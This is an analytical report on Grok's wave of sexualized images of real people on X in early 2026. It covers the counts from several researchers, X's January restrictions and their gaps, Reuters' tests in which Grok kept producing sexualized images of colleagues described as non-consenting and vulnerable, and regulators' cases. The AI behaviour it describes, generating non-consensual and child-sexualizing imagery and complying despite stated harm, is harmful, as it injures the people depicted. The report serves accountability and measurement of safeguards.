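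The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* may offer a more direct comparison. It attributes to CCDH a figure of almost two million images of women, which would be about 43% of the total, almost the same share as the Times found. But the match is weak evidence because the newspaper may have confused CCDH's results with the Times's figure of 1.8 million, published the same day.

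AI Forensics independently found a similar result. If 53% of its images showed people in minimal attire and 81% of these were women, then about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire. Bouchaud confirmed the model's proportions by checking 100 images by hand, which would reveal a large error but could miss one of several percentage points.

The agreement is encouraging because the three groups used different AI models and collected their pictures separately, but the dates they covered only partly overlap. The AI Forensics set begins on Christmas Day, before Musk's posts. Without a breakdown by day, it can't establish whether half of Grok's pictures were already revealing before he joined in. Grok's output rose so sharply on December 31 that most of the 20,000 images could have come from the last two days.

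The 1.8 million figure is safer to quote as a minimum because it excludes men and probably many borderline pictures. CCDH's three million is a sound estimate of the broader number of images in which Grok showed anyone in a sexual or revealing way.

### 6,700 an hour, not 6,700 a day

Two versions of Oh's figure have circulated, one 24 times the other. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* reported that Grok had produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive images "in a 24-hour period". Bloomberg's original article, *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), gives 6,700 "every hour" during a 24-hour analysis. Indicator seems to have mistaken the length of the analysis for the time Grok took to produce 6,700 images.

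The daily totals also rule out the lower figure of 6,700 sexualized images a day. Conger and colleagues at the Times counted 4.4 million images in nine days, or about 489,000 a day. If only 6,700 of those had been sexualized, the share would have been 1.4%, but the other studies found 41% to 65%. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized. If that 85% had been only 6,700 images a day, Grok would have been posting fewer than 8,000 images a day in total, about a sixtieth of the Times count.

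Oh's count of 6,700 an hour comes to about 161,000 sexualized images for the day. The Times's estimate averages 200,000 a day of women alone, and CCDH's averages 273,000 a day of all people. Oh's figure is lower than both but of the same order of magnitude.

Her two figures still do not fully match the Times's data. If 161,000 images were 85% of the total, Grok posted about 189,000 images that day, well under half of the Times's daily average. Oh may have captured only part of the account's output, or the 85% may refer to a different set of images. The Star's article does not explain how Oh collected or classified the images, so 85% is the least reliable of the published shares.

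Indicator also cites a much lower count from Copyleaks, which makes software for detecting AI content. On December 31, Copyleaks found about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute in the stream of pictures it observed, compared with CCDH's average of 190 sexualized images a minute. Copyleaks was looking for a narrower category than CCDH and called its estimate conservative. Nobody can scale its count up without knowing how much of Grok's output passed through that stream, and the count does not contradict the larger estimates.

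### Comparison with deepfake websites

Oh compared Grok with other sites that host such images and found that "the other top five websites" averaged 79 new undressing images an hour in the same 24 hours. It is unclear whether this is the average for each site or for all five combined. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats it as the combined figure, which would mean that Grok produced 85 times as many as the five together. If each site averaged 79, the five produced 395 an hour, and Grok produced 17 times as many.

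The comparison leaves out the images that nudifier services make privately for customers. Oh's figures are good evidence that X had become the largest public source of such images that week, but they can't show that Grok made more of them than all the private services did.

Conger and colleagues instead compared Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that was once among the largest devoted to fake images of real people. At its most popular, in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, according to researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego. At the average rate the Times estimated, Grok posted 43,000 sexualized images of women in a little over five hours.

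The five-hour comparison is loose. Making a video took far more effort than posting a reply on X, and the forum's videos were sexual deepfakes, while much of Grok's output showed people in bikinis and underwear. The number of people in the Grok pictures is also unknown. The comparison is a fairer measure of how easy Grok had made it to produce sexualized images than of harm.

### Real people, consent and the law

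Conger and colleagues refer to a "burst of nonconsensual images", but the models they used detected only women and sexual content, not whether anyone had consented. Engadget points out that CCDH did not examine users' requests. CCDH's count of three million images therefore includes both photographs of real women that strangers had altered and pictures of people who do not exist, which Grok made from users' written descriptions.

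Other evidence suggests that the first kind was common. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts mentioning the Grok account and found that 95.3% were replies, of which 97.5% were to someone else's post. About a quarter or more of the 50,000 posts were requests for images, and words such as "her", "remove" and "bikini" were especially frequent in those requests. The reply percentages cover every kind of message to Grok, including requests to check facts, so they don't measure the share of pictures that altered a stranger's photo.

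Most of the people in the pictures were not famous. Gemini recognized a public figure in 6% of the AI Forensics images. The most frequent were Donald Trump, Musk and several footballers, though they may often have been fully dressed. CCDH's sample included sexualized pictures of Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister.

Some of the people pictured had consented. Indicator observed that adult performers were asking Grok to undress their own pictures to gain from the attention, and that some of these performers were AI-generated. By January 9 their images made up a sizable part of what visitors to the account could see. Fontana and colleagues looked for signs of consent in the wording of requests, but warn that wording is only a clue, because a user can pretend to be the woman in a photo, and a woman's friend can make a request with her permission.

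Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, told Bloomberg that users treated her own pictures as permission to use Grok to show her in fetish outfits and contorted poses. She had posted a notice refusing consent to edits, but it had no effect. One user who knew she had survived cancer asked Grok to make her bald.

The number of images also differs from the number of victims, because one person can appear in several images. A 23-year-old student whom Bloomberg calls Maddie had posted a photo of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger had Grok remove him and put her in a bikini, and another had Grok replace the bikini with dental floss. A researcher would count both images. Popular targets could appear in far more, and no study estimated how many different people the January images showed.

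If a quarter of the 1.8 million sexualized images of women showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 450,000 images in nine days. The true share is unknown, but it was probably higher, given how people used the account.

The estimates also do not show how many images were illegal, since that can depend on consent and other facts that the researchers did not check. Indicator doubted that bikini pictures would qualify for removal under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law against publishing intimate images without consent. The law is stricter for pictures of children, but a picture of a child in a swimsuit is not automatically illegal. CCDH described its 101 images of children as sexualized but did not determine whether each one was illegal.

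### Pictures made in private

All four estimates exclude the pictures that people made privately with the Grok app, on Grok.com or with X's own tools, which probably far outnumber the public ones. TechBriefly (2026) reported that xAI executives presented figures in February 2026 showing that Grok Imagine, the image and video generator, had made more than six billion images in the previous 30 days. That is about 200 million a day, while the public account posted an average of 420,000 a day during the 11 days that CCDH studied.

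The figures cover different periods, and xAI did not explain how it counted, so the six billion may include several versions for each request. Even if that number were ten times too high, the public pictures would be only about 2% of the private ones. If one in 730 private images was sexualized, people were privately making as many sexualized images each day as the account posted on an average day of the wave.

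The four estimates also leave out video. xAI announced on February 2 that Imagine had made 1.245 billion videos in 30 days (Social Media Today, 2026). The company offered this number as proof of success and did not say what Imagine's pictures or videos showed.

Outsiders have seen little of the private material, but what they have seen is more explicit than the pictures on X. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,000 user conversations with Grok, in which the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of the people shown looked like minors, and AI Forensics reported that material to French regulators. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery online, found that people had used the Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

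These conversations are not a random sample of private use, because researchers can reach them only after a link has become available. People who share links to pornography may be very different from people who make birthday cards and keep them private. The private material includes some of the worst images in the affair, but only xAI could soundly estimate how many exist, by sampling its own output, and it told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable method for doing so.

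### Musk's "literally zero"

On January 14, 2026, Musk wrote in a post quoted by TechRadar that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", adding, "Literally zero." Eight days later, CCDH published its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children. News coverage has often presented the two numbers as if they contradicted each other.

Musk's denial and CCDH's count can both be true, because Musk denied only nudity, while CCDH also counted images of children in underwear, swimwear or sexual poses. In one of CCDH's examples, a user had Grok turn a selfie that a girl took before school into a picture of her in a bikini. CCDH's published totals do not separate nude images from the others, so readers cannot tell from them whether the sample contained any.

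Musk also spoke only of what he knew, and counting pictures on X cannot establish that. His claim covered more pictures than CCDH's because it included everything Grok had made, even pictures in the app that no outsider could count.

TechRadar objected that Musk was denying something nobody had accused Grok of. This is largely fair to the debate about X, where critics were complaining about bikinis and sexual poses. But it overlooks the Internet Watch Foundation's finding about the app, and the xAI tutors who had told Business Insider four months earlier that Grok sometimes produced child sexual abuse material. Neither account, as reported, specifies whether the children in the images were naked.

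Musk's denial covered only nudity, but the company already had reason to know that Grok was making sexualized images. X Corp. and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they began investigating on December 28, when they became aware that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual imagery. That same day, the Grok account apologized for a picture of two girls "in sexualized attire", whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. On January 5, AI Forensics published findings that included a case where Grok complied with a user's request for an explicitly sexual picture of a teenager who had posted a photo of herself. That report had been public for nine days when Musk wrote "literally zero", though he may not have read it.

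## The restrictions of January 2026, and whether the images stopped

On January 14, 2026, the day Musk wrote "literally zero", X announced that Grok's public account would stop editing real people into revealing clothing. The announcement covered only some of Grok's products, and the companies restricted the others later, differently, or not at all. Many news outlets nevertheless took the announcement to mean that Grok would no longer make any sexualized images of real people.

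| Date | Restriction | Where it applied | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 or 9 | Only paying subscribers could request pictures | The public Grok account on X | What subscribers could request; the "Edit image" button, the app and the website, for everyone |
| January 14 | No edits that put real people in revealing clothing | The public Grok account, worldwide | The app and the website |
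| January 14 | No new pictures of real people in revealing clothing where the law forbids them | Grok on X, with a similar block promised for the app | Places where such pictures are legal |
| By March 19 | Only paying subscribers could use Grok Imagine | The app and the website | What subscribers could request |

### How the restrictions worked

Conger and colleagues date the first limit to January 8, while Futurism (2026) gives January 9, perhaps because the change came late in the American evening. Non-subscribers who asked the public account for a picture now got an invitation to subscribe. The limit did not change what Grok would do for subscribers. Futurism pointed out that they could still have it undress strangers in pictures, and that the website still produced graphic images for free.

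Rediff's *X blocks Grok from creating explicit images after complaints* (2026) reports that X called the limit an extra layer of protection for women and children, presumably because subscribers leave payment details, which makes them easier to trace. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, critics accused the company of charging for abuse. The two views are compatible. Few people will subscribe to join a passing joke, and Conger and colleagues found that the number of images dropped significantly after the change, but determined harassers who already subscribed kept their access.

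X went further on January 14, when its safety team announced that it had "implemented technological measures" against "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" (quoted in TechSpot, 2026). X evidently meant edits that put people in such clothing, though the wording literally describes photos of people already wearing it. The block also applied to subscribers.

X's restriction on generating new pictures was narrower. The German broadcaster DW quotes the safety team as saying it would "geoblock" this ability, which means switching it off for users in particular places. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked edits in every country but blocked the generation of real people in revealing clothing only where such images are illegal.

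The worldwide block covered editing, such as uploading a photo of a colleague and asking for different clothes. This dealt with the main danger to people who aren't famous, at least on the public account, because the model usually can't produce their likeness without a photo. But a user can generate an image of an actress by typing her name and describing an outfit, since the model can already produce a rough likeness of her. Celebrities' protection from generated images still depended on the law where the user was.

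The rule on image edits named only the Grok account, so it is unclear whether it covered the "Edit image" button. X's announcement did not address the Grok app, according to Sherwood News, and xAI promised only country-specific limits there. PBS reported that week that the new measures had not stopped the app from generating explicit images.

Reports also differ on how much of Grok xAI put behind a paywall in January. The Nightly's *X blocks Grok from editing real people into bikinis after abuse allegations* says xAI was moving all its image tools there. TechSpot says the change affected only image tools used through the Grok account on X. TechSpot's narrower account fits the fact that xAI did not close Grok Imagine to free users of the app and website until March.

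### What the company and Musk claimed

Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) opens by reporting that xAI was stopping people from creating such images with Grok, a broader claim than any in X's own statement. Huo's *Elon Musk's X to block AI chatbot Grok from making explicit images* (2026) more exactly described a bar on tagging the chatbot to make explicit public images of real people.

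X's claim about its "technological measures" would be true if the public account nearly always rejected requests to put a real person in revealing clothes. One failure would not disprove it, because every filter makes mistakes, but it would be false if the account regularly fulfilled straightforward requests. Pictures made in the app and pictures of invented people are irrelevant to the claim.

The claim about limits by country has to be tested differently, by requesting a picture from a place where it is illegal and seeing whether Grok makes it. A successful request from a place where the picture is legal doesn't show that the limits failed, because the company promised little there.

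In the same announcement, X said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. Grok's output alone can't prove or disprove that statement of policy. The relevant evidence is how X treats such images once it knows about them. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X also promised to remove all posts containing child sexual abuse or non-consensual nudity. An outsider could check that promise by reporting such posts and seeing how long they stay up.

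Musk's claim that Grok refuses anything illegal would be refuted by a single illegal image made from an ordinary request. But he allowed for "adversarial hacking" without defining it, so the company could blame almost any failure on that. His promise of immediate fixes is easier to check, because a request should soon stop working after someone reports it as a problem.

Musk does not appear to have claimed later that the images had stopped. The usage policy of August 2026 forbids users to undress real people, but it contains no claim that the images had stopped and no information about how often Grok would comply with such requests.

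### Early checks

Sherwood News found two gaps within hours. A subscriber had replied to X's announcement by asking Grok to put the post itself "in a bikini", and Grok responded with a picture of a woman who did not seem to be real. The Sherwood reporter, who was not a subscriber, could then edit the picture to make her "17 years old", so some form of editing was still free, perhaps through the button. The edited picture did not break the new rule, which covered only real people, but the company had just promised zero tolerance of child sexual exploitation.

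Over the following week, Grok largely ignored requests on X to put women in bikinis, according to Conger and colleagues, but it still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The filter seems to have been designed closely around the complaint in the news. People kept asking for bikini images and mostly didn't get them, which is the best early evidence that the restriction had an effect.

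Siddiqui and colleagues found that the app still made such images for US users, but they did not report how many requests they made or how many worked, so their result does not show how easy the images were to get. It also does not prove that xAI broke its promise about the app. It is doubtful whether US law forbids a bikini edit, so the promise may have required nothing of xAI in most of the country.

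CBS News reported on January 26 that verified X users and users of the Grok app and website could still use Grok to undress people in images without their consent. After Indonesia lifted its ban on Grok on February 1, Engadget judged in *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) that the safeguards stopped the more obvious requests but not inventive ones. The headline also raises the possibility that xAI tuned its filters mainly on pictures of women, in which case they would work less well for everyone else.

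### The Reuters trials

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on February 3, 2026, describes a more systematic test that its reporters carried out in January. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results in detail.

Nine reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, gave Grok photos of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented stories in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed. Everyone pictured had knowingly taken part, so the reporters could test how Grok responds to a stated lack of consent without harming someone who had refused.

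In the first batch, from January 14 to 16, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In the second, on January 27 and 28, it did so for 29 of 43, or 67%. Reuters could not tell whether the drop reflected a change at xAI or randomness. Randomness is quite possible, because two batches of these sizes would differ by this much at least one time in ten even if Grok's true rate had stayed the same.

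The second batch is the better test of the restrictions because the first began on the day X announced them, and some of its prompts may have reached Grok before the new measures were fully working. In the second batch, two weeks later, Grok still complied about two thirds of the time.

Warnings did not guarantee a refusal. In 31 of the 45 cases in the first batch in which Grok produced the images, the reporter had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the images would be used to degrade the person. One reporter in London told Grok that a shy colleague had been abused as a child and did not consent. Grok made the images, and made more after the reporter said he was crying. Because the counts leave out warnings that preceded a refusal, they can't show whether warnings made Grok more likely to refuse.

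Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times across the two batches. It replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the others it gave no answer, showed a generic error or returned a picture of a different, apparently invented person. The substitution could have been a safeguard, since Musk's rule allows more for imaginary adults than for real ones, or it could have been a fault in the image editor.

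OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all of the same or nearly identical prompts, which suggests that the requests were clear enough for a chatbot to recognize as improper. ChatGPT responded that changing someone's clothing without consent violates ethical and privacy guidelines, a reason for refusing that Grok usually failed to act on.

The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results are little evidence for or against Musk's claim that Grok refuses anything illegal. They also don't refute X's claim about its public account, because The Independent does not specify whether the reporters used X, the app or the website. It reports that the public account no longer produced the same flood of sexualized images. Most of the reporters were men, and the published totals do not separate pictures of men from pictures of women. If Grok was stricter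 about women by then, the 67% figure overstates how often it would have sexualized a woman on request.

xAI sent Reuters only its automatic press reply. Reuters had first asked for comment five days before the second batch, so Musk's promise to fix such failures immediately had time to take effect. Either xAI had not treated these results as a bug or it had not managed to fix them.

### A sample of two million conversations

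The only large measurement of the public account after the restrictions comes from Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. In late 2025 they asked X for data under a European law that gives researchers access to public information from large platforms, but X refused. So they set up ten accounts to visit Grok's replies page at random times each day and save the latest conversations. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules.

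Between February 19 and March 27, 2026, researchers collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok made an image in 51,477 of them, about one in 40. The images in 1,436 of those had disappeared before the analysis, which left 50,041 conversations.

An AI model, Qwen3.5, then compared the user's request, the original photo and Grok's picture. It flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok seemed to have provided it. One researcher read them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding the 57 confirmed cases in which users presented themselves as the person pictured, the rate is 2.94%.

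The cases were spread over many days, with a rate in the low single digits on most days, above 4% on several, and above 6% once. X's claim to have prevented such edits was therefore not completely true. But the researchers counted only successful requests, so their rate can't show how often Grok refused. If users made 3,000 such requests, Grok refused about half of them, and if they made 30,000, it refused 95%.

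#### How far off the rate could be

Some of the missing pictures could be abusive, because X or an embarrassed user is more likely to delete a sexual fake than a harmless image. If all 1,436 missing conversations had contained intimate imagery, the rate would be 5.8%. The true rate must be lower, since people delete posts for many reasons.

Qwen3.5 may also have missed cases. In a test on 200 conversations, it found about 98% of the cases human reviewers had identified. That figure may be too high, because half of the test conversations were ones it had already flagged, while in the full set unflagged conversations outnumber flagged ones by 18 to one. If the model missed one real case in every hundred unflagged conversations, that would add 474 cases and bring the rate to 4%. Even combined with the worst assumption about missing pictures, the rate would stay below 7%.

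The count of 1,526 could also be too high. Fontana and colleagues had only one person review the flagged cases, to spare others from seeing them, and a stricter reviewer might have confirmed fewer. Consent is uncertain too, because the researchers could judge it only from the wording of requests.

#### Who the targets were

Nearly 86% of the confirmed conversations each targeted one person. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls, the same share AI Forensics found among people in minimal attire around the new year, so the restrictions do not seem to have changed whom users chose.

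The targets included content creators (25%), celebrities (24%) and private individuals (23%), with smaller shares of adult performers and politicians. These figures are rough, because the model that assigned the roles was right in only 52% of the cases the researchers checked. It had only a photo and part of a profile to work from, and it often confused private individuals with content creators. The researchers think they may have undercounted private individuals.

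The singer Billie Eilish and the actor Sydney Sweeney came up most often, but each appeared in only 28 conversations, less than 2% of the total. Donald Trump appeared in 20, and Musk was also among the most frequent targets.

Most requests involved making a person's clothes more revealing or changing the outfit, and others altered the person's pose, body or surroundings. Only about 5% of the cases involved replacing someone's clothes with swimwear. In January, bikinis had been the typical request, and X named them in its announcement. The low share suggests that the block worked fairly well against the requests it targeted, while people found other ways to sexualize someone. The bikini trend may also have faded by itself, since jokes on social media rarely last three months.

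#### A small group of repeat users

The confirmed cases came from 839 people, about 4% of everyone in the sample who had asked Grok for an image. Most had only one case, but the 170 people with two or more accounted for 56% of the total. The nine most active people accounted for 309 cases, an average of 34 each in 37 days.

The sample caught only part of each person's activity on X, so those nine averages are probably too low, and some people who appeared in it once may have made other such pictures.

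X had presented its paywall as protection, and anyone using the public account by then should have been a paying subscriber. The company presumably had billing details for all nine users, and their requests were public. Cases from repeat users still appeared throughout the five weeks, so X's ability to identify subscribers was evidently not enough to stop the heaviest users quickly. Fontana and colleagues do not report whether X suspended any of these accounts.

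Suspending the nine would have removed about a fifth of the cases, and suspending all 170 would have removed more than half. The other 44% came from people who appeared only once, and a filter that checks images before Grok posts them would be more useful against them. The researchers also cite an audit of 43 incidents of targeted sexualization, in which Lefkowitz argued that the paywall had made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

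### Comparing 3 percent with January's 65 percent

Fontana and colleagues warn against reading their 3% as a rise or a fall, because they have no data from before the restrictions. Comparing it with CCDH's estimate that 65% of Grok's images in early January were sexualized therefore doesn't establish that the problem had shrunk by 95%.

CCDH's 65% includes images of invented people and of users who wanted pictures of themselves, and it would have included a swimwear advertisement made with Grok. Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok produced it. CCDH counted individual images, and one conversation can contain several.

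The mix of users had changed too. The share of images that are sexualized can fall because people make fewer of them or because people make more harmless images. If an account posts 100 sexualized images and 100 birthday cards one month, then another 100 sexualized images and 1,900 birthday cards the next, the share falls from 50% to 5% even though the number of sexualized images is the same.

The share of Grok's images that sexualized real people at a user's request almost certainly fell after early January, though nobody can say by how much. If the Delft method would also have found a rate of 3% in early January, only about one in 21 of the images that CCDH called sexualized would have shown a real person whom a user had asked Grok to sexualize. That is hard to believe when so many users were replying to strangers' photos.

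The number of images very probably fell as well. The Delft sample contained about 41 confirmed cases among some 55,000 conversations a day. In early January, according to Conger and colleagues, Grok posted an average of about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day. Assume that only a tenth of those, or 20,000, would have met the stricter definition. Grok could have kept up that pace in March only if the researchers caught one public conversation in 485, which would mean that X's users held nearly 27 million of them a day. SpaceX counted 117 million people who used Grok's AI features at least once that month, in public or in private.

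It is much harder to say which measure reduced the number of images. The paywall had already cut it before X announced the block on edits. Public attention was also fading, and some users may have switched to the app, where nobody was monitoring the images. A researcher could separate these causes with daily counts of requests and refusals since December, which only the company has.

None of these calculations covers private use. The researchers sampled the public account's page of replies, which doesn't include conversations in the app or on the website. xAI's figures suggest that people made far more pictures in the app and on the website than through the public account. The March paywall must have kept some free users from making abusive images in private, but no one has published a measurement of what subscribers made afterward.

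### The images Wired found in June

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports on a Wired investigation, published on June 11, which found that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit fakes of prominent women made without their consent. xAI removed the ones Wired found.

When a user shares a Grok picture by link, the file stays on the company's servers and anyone with the link can open it. A picture still available in June could therefore have been made in December, before any of the restrictions. This makes the finding weaker evidence than Reuters' trials of how Grok would respond to a new request, but stronger evidence of how well the company removed existing pictures.

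xAI acted after journalists pointed out the files, which reflects poorly on the company. The files were on its own system, and the women in them were famous, which should make them the easiest people for software to recognize. A woman whose images no journalist is looking for would have to find the link herself.

X had trouble removing non-consensual nude images even before Grok could edit photos. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers reported some images to X as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright, but removed none of the others within three weeks. The study predates the promises of January 2026, so it can't show whether X has kept them, but repeating the test would.

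There is less evidence for the months since. The Delft sample ends before X added a new image editor in April, and Reuters ran its trials before xAI put Grok Imagine behind a paywall. No one appears to have published a comparable trial of the current products. A useful trial would send the same requests through the public account, X's editors, the app and the website. It would use photos of equal numbers of consenting men and women and record every refusal.

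## What regulators outside the United States did and found

By early December 2026, the European Union, Britain, Ireland and France all had open cases over Grok's sexualized images, but none appears to have fined Musk's companies for them. Canada's privacy commissioner, who has no power to fine, had published full findings. The authorities were applying different laws, so each had to prove something different.

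| Authority | Start of the Grok case (2026) | Legal duty at issue | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | January 26 | Assess and reduce the risks of putting Grok on X | Open |
| Ofcom (UK) | January 12 | Protect UK users from illegal content | Open, with a narrower scope since October 14 |
| Privacy commissioner (Canada) | January 15 | Get consent, and use personal information only for appropriate purposes | Violations found on June 11, not yet resolved |
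| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | February 3 | Handle personal data lawfully | No known decision |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | February | Handle personal data lawfully | No known decision |
| Paris prosecutor | January 2 | Criminal law | With investigating judges since May |

### The European Union's case against X

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to look for and reduce the risks their services create. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) traces these duties to Articles 34 and 35. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission is investigating whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report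 before deploying any Grok feature with a critical impact on those risks.

The Commission should be able to establish easily whether X sent such a report, though the two could still disagree about which features had a critical impact. The Commission does not have to show that Musk wanted the images, or that any particular image was illegal. X had to consider risks including gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being, and even a lawful edit that put someone in a bikini could contribute to both.

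*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed under the DSA mentions Grok as a risk. Vergnolle found that X treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting access. In one report, X described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". xAI had given sexualized deepfakes the same rating in its privacy assessment.

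Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and belonged in the reports either way. X could argue that Grok is another company's product, and that it has no more reason to assess Grok than any other account. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its public Grok account is in many ways "like any other user account on X". But X puts a Grok editing button on other people's photographs, and X Corp. itself provides the version of Grok inside X's own tools. The Commission has not yet ruled on this.

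The usual next step would be preliminary findings, which X could answer before the Commission decided whether to fine it. The Commission opened a case against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on December 3, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At the same speed, the Grok case would reach that stage in the second half of 2028, though a single case is a poor basis for a forecast.

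The Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA at the end of 2025, before it opened the Grok case, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes how, in June 2025, X refused such data to AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog group that wanted to detect accounts promoting "nudify" tools. Marsh welcomed the fine but thought it hesitant after such long-running violations. The refusals made it harder for outsiders to measure what Grok was doing, as the Delft researchers found when X turned them down too.

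### Ofcom's case in Britain

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Three days after that, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images. Ofcom (2026) called this "a welcome development" but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse and CSAM, and remove such material swiftly once they know about it. These duties took effect in March 2025, shortly before the public Grok account began editing photographs.

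But the Act has a large gap. On February 3 Ofcom decided that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornographic material. Ofcom can clearly act on a picture that Grok posts in a public thread on X, but it may not be able to act on the same picture if someone makes it in the app and keeps it on a phone. Since people seem to have made far more images privately than in public, a ruling against X might not affect most of Grok's output.

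In February and March, Ofcom ran what it called a behavioural audit, testing X and Grok from accounts and devices it controlled. The audit could provide evidence that outside researchers lack, but Ofcom's case page gives no results.

On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the investigation. It had found that some accounts could open age-restricted pornography on X without proof that the user was an adult. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom stopped investigating X's compliance with the duties that specifically protect children, without deciding whether X had broken them. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, so the narrower scope does not suggest that the Grok case is weak. Ofcom is still investigating X's compliance with its duties on illegal content, including CSAM. It has not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which would set out its case against X. It aims to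 publish another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The DSA caps fines at 6% of worldwide turnover. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, took in $3.2 billion in 2025. If only that revenue counted, the maximum fines would be about $320 million in Britain and $190 million in the EU. Both would be higher if all of SpaceX's revenue counted.

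In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site or to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw. This is slow, as Ofcom's head of online safety explains in *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee. Ofcom can start the process only while a breach continues, and even a temporary order takes nearly as much evidence as a full one. A company could therefore avoid a block by fixing its product before the hearing, however serious the earlier breach. Griffiths suggested that Ofcom could be given the power to require urgent action itself. That power would have been useful against Grok, which made millions of images in less than two weeks.

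### Canada's finding that Grok broke privacy law

Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, had been investigating X Corp. since February 2025 over an earlier complaint. On January 15, 2026, he extended the investigation to Grok's explicit images and opened a related one into xAI (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). His June 11 findings apply the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which requires businesses to get consent to use personal information. Even with consent, they may use it only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

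The companies are American, so Dufresne first had to establish that Canadian law applied. X Corp. had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada in April 2025, and xAI had about 1.3 million in February 2026. Both companies also earned money there, and he found this connection strong enough for the law to apply without a physical office.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada then found that a fake picture contains personal information about the woman whose face it shows, even if Grok invented the body. A deepfake appears to be about a specific person, and the law covers information about an identifiable person even when it is false. Otherwise, privacy law would protect a woman if someone published a real nude photograph of her but not if they published a convincing fake.

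Canadian guidance generally requires express consent when information is sensitive, when its use would surprise the person, or when it risks significant harm. Dufresne found that sexualized deepfakes met all three conditions. People who post a vacation photo do not expect a stranger to turn it into sexual material, and some people in the photos had not posted them. Possible harms included blackmail and job loss.

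X Corp. and xAI had no process for getting consent and argued that they did not need one. They said users collected and used the information, by choosing a photo and typing a request, and did so for "personal" and "artistic" purposes that PIPEDA does not regulate.

Dufresne answered that the companies had built and run the tool and offered it as part of a business, and that their own privacy policies described how they collected users' prompts and files. He has the stronger argument on this point, which is central to the case. A company that sells pencils never receives the drawings, whereas Grok's users sent photographs to the companies' computers, which made the new pictures and, in public threads, published them. The user chose the victim and may also be responsible, but the company still took part in processing her photo.

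The commissioner next asked whether the purpose was appropriate. He accepted that the companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image editor, but not one that allows nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes. He reasoned that they could have built strong safeguards before launch and still given users an editor at comparable cost. He offered no cost figures, so this is one of the less well-supported steps in his argument. He acknowledged that checking everyone's consent might be impractical on a service like X, but held that the companies had to prevent the images instead, because their own design decisions had created that difficulty.

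X Corp. assessed the privacy risks of Aurora, the earlier image model, but did not extend the assessment to Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after its release. In that update, X Corp. wrote that the events of late December showed "the effectiveness" of its procedure for handling incidents. Dufresne disagreed, because X Corp. had started its crisis procedure on December 28 but technical measures did not follow for more than ten days.

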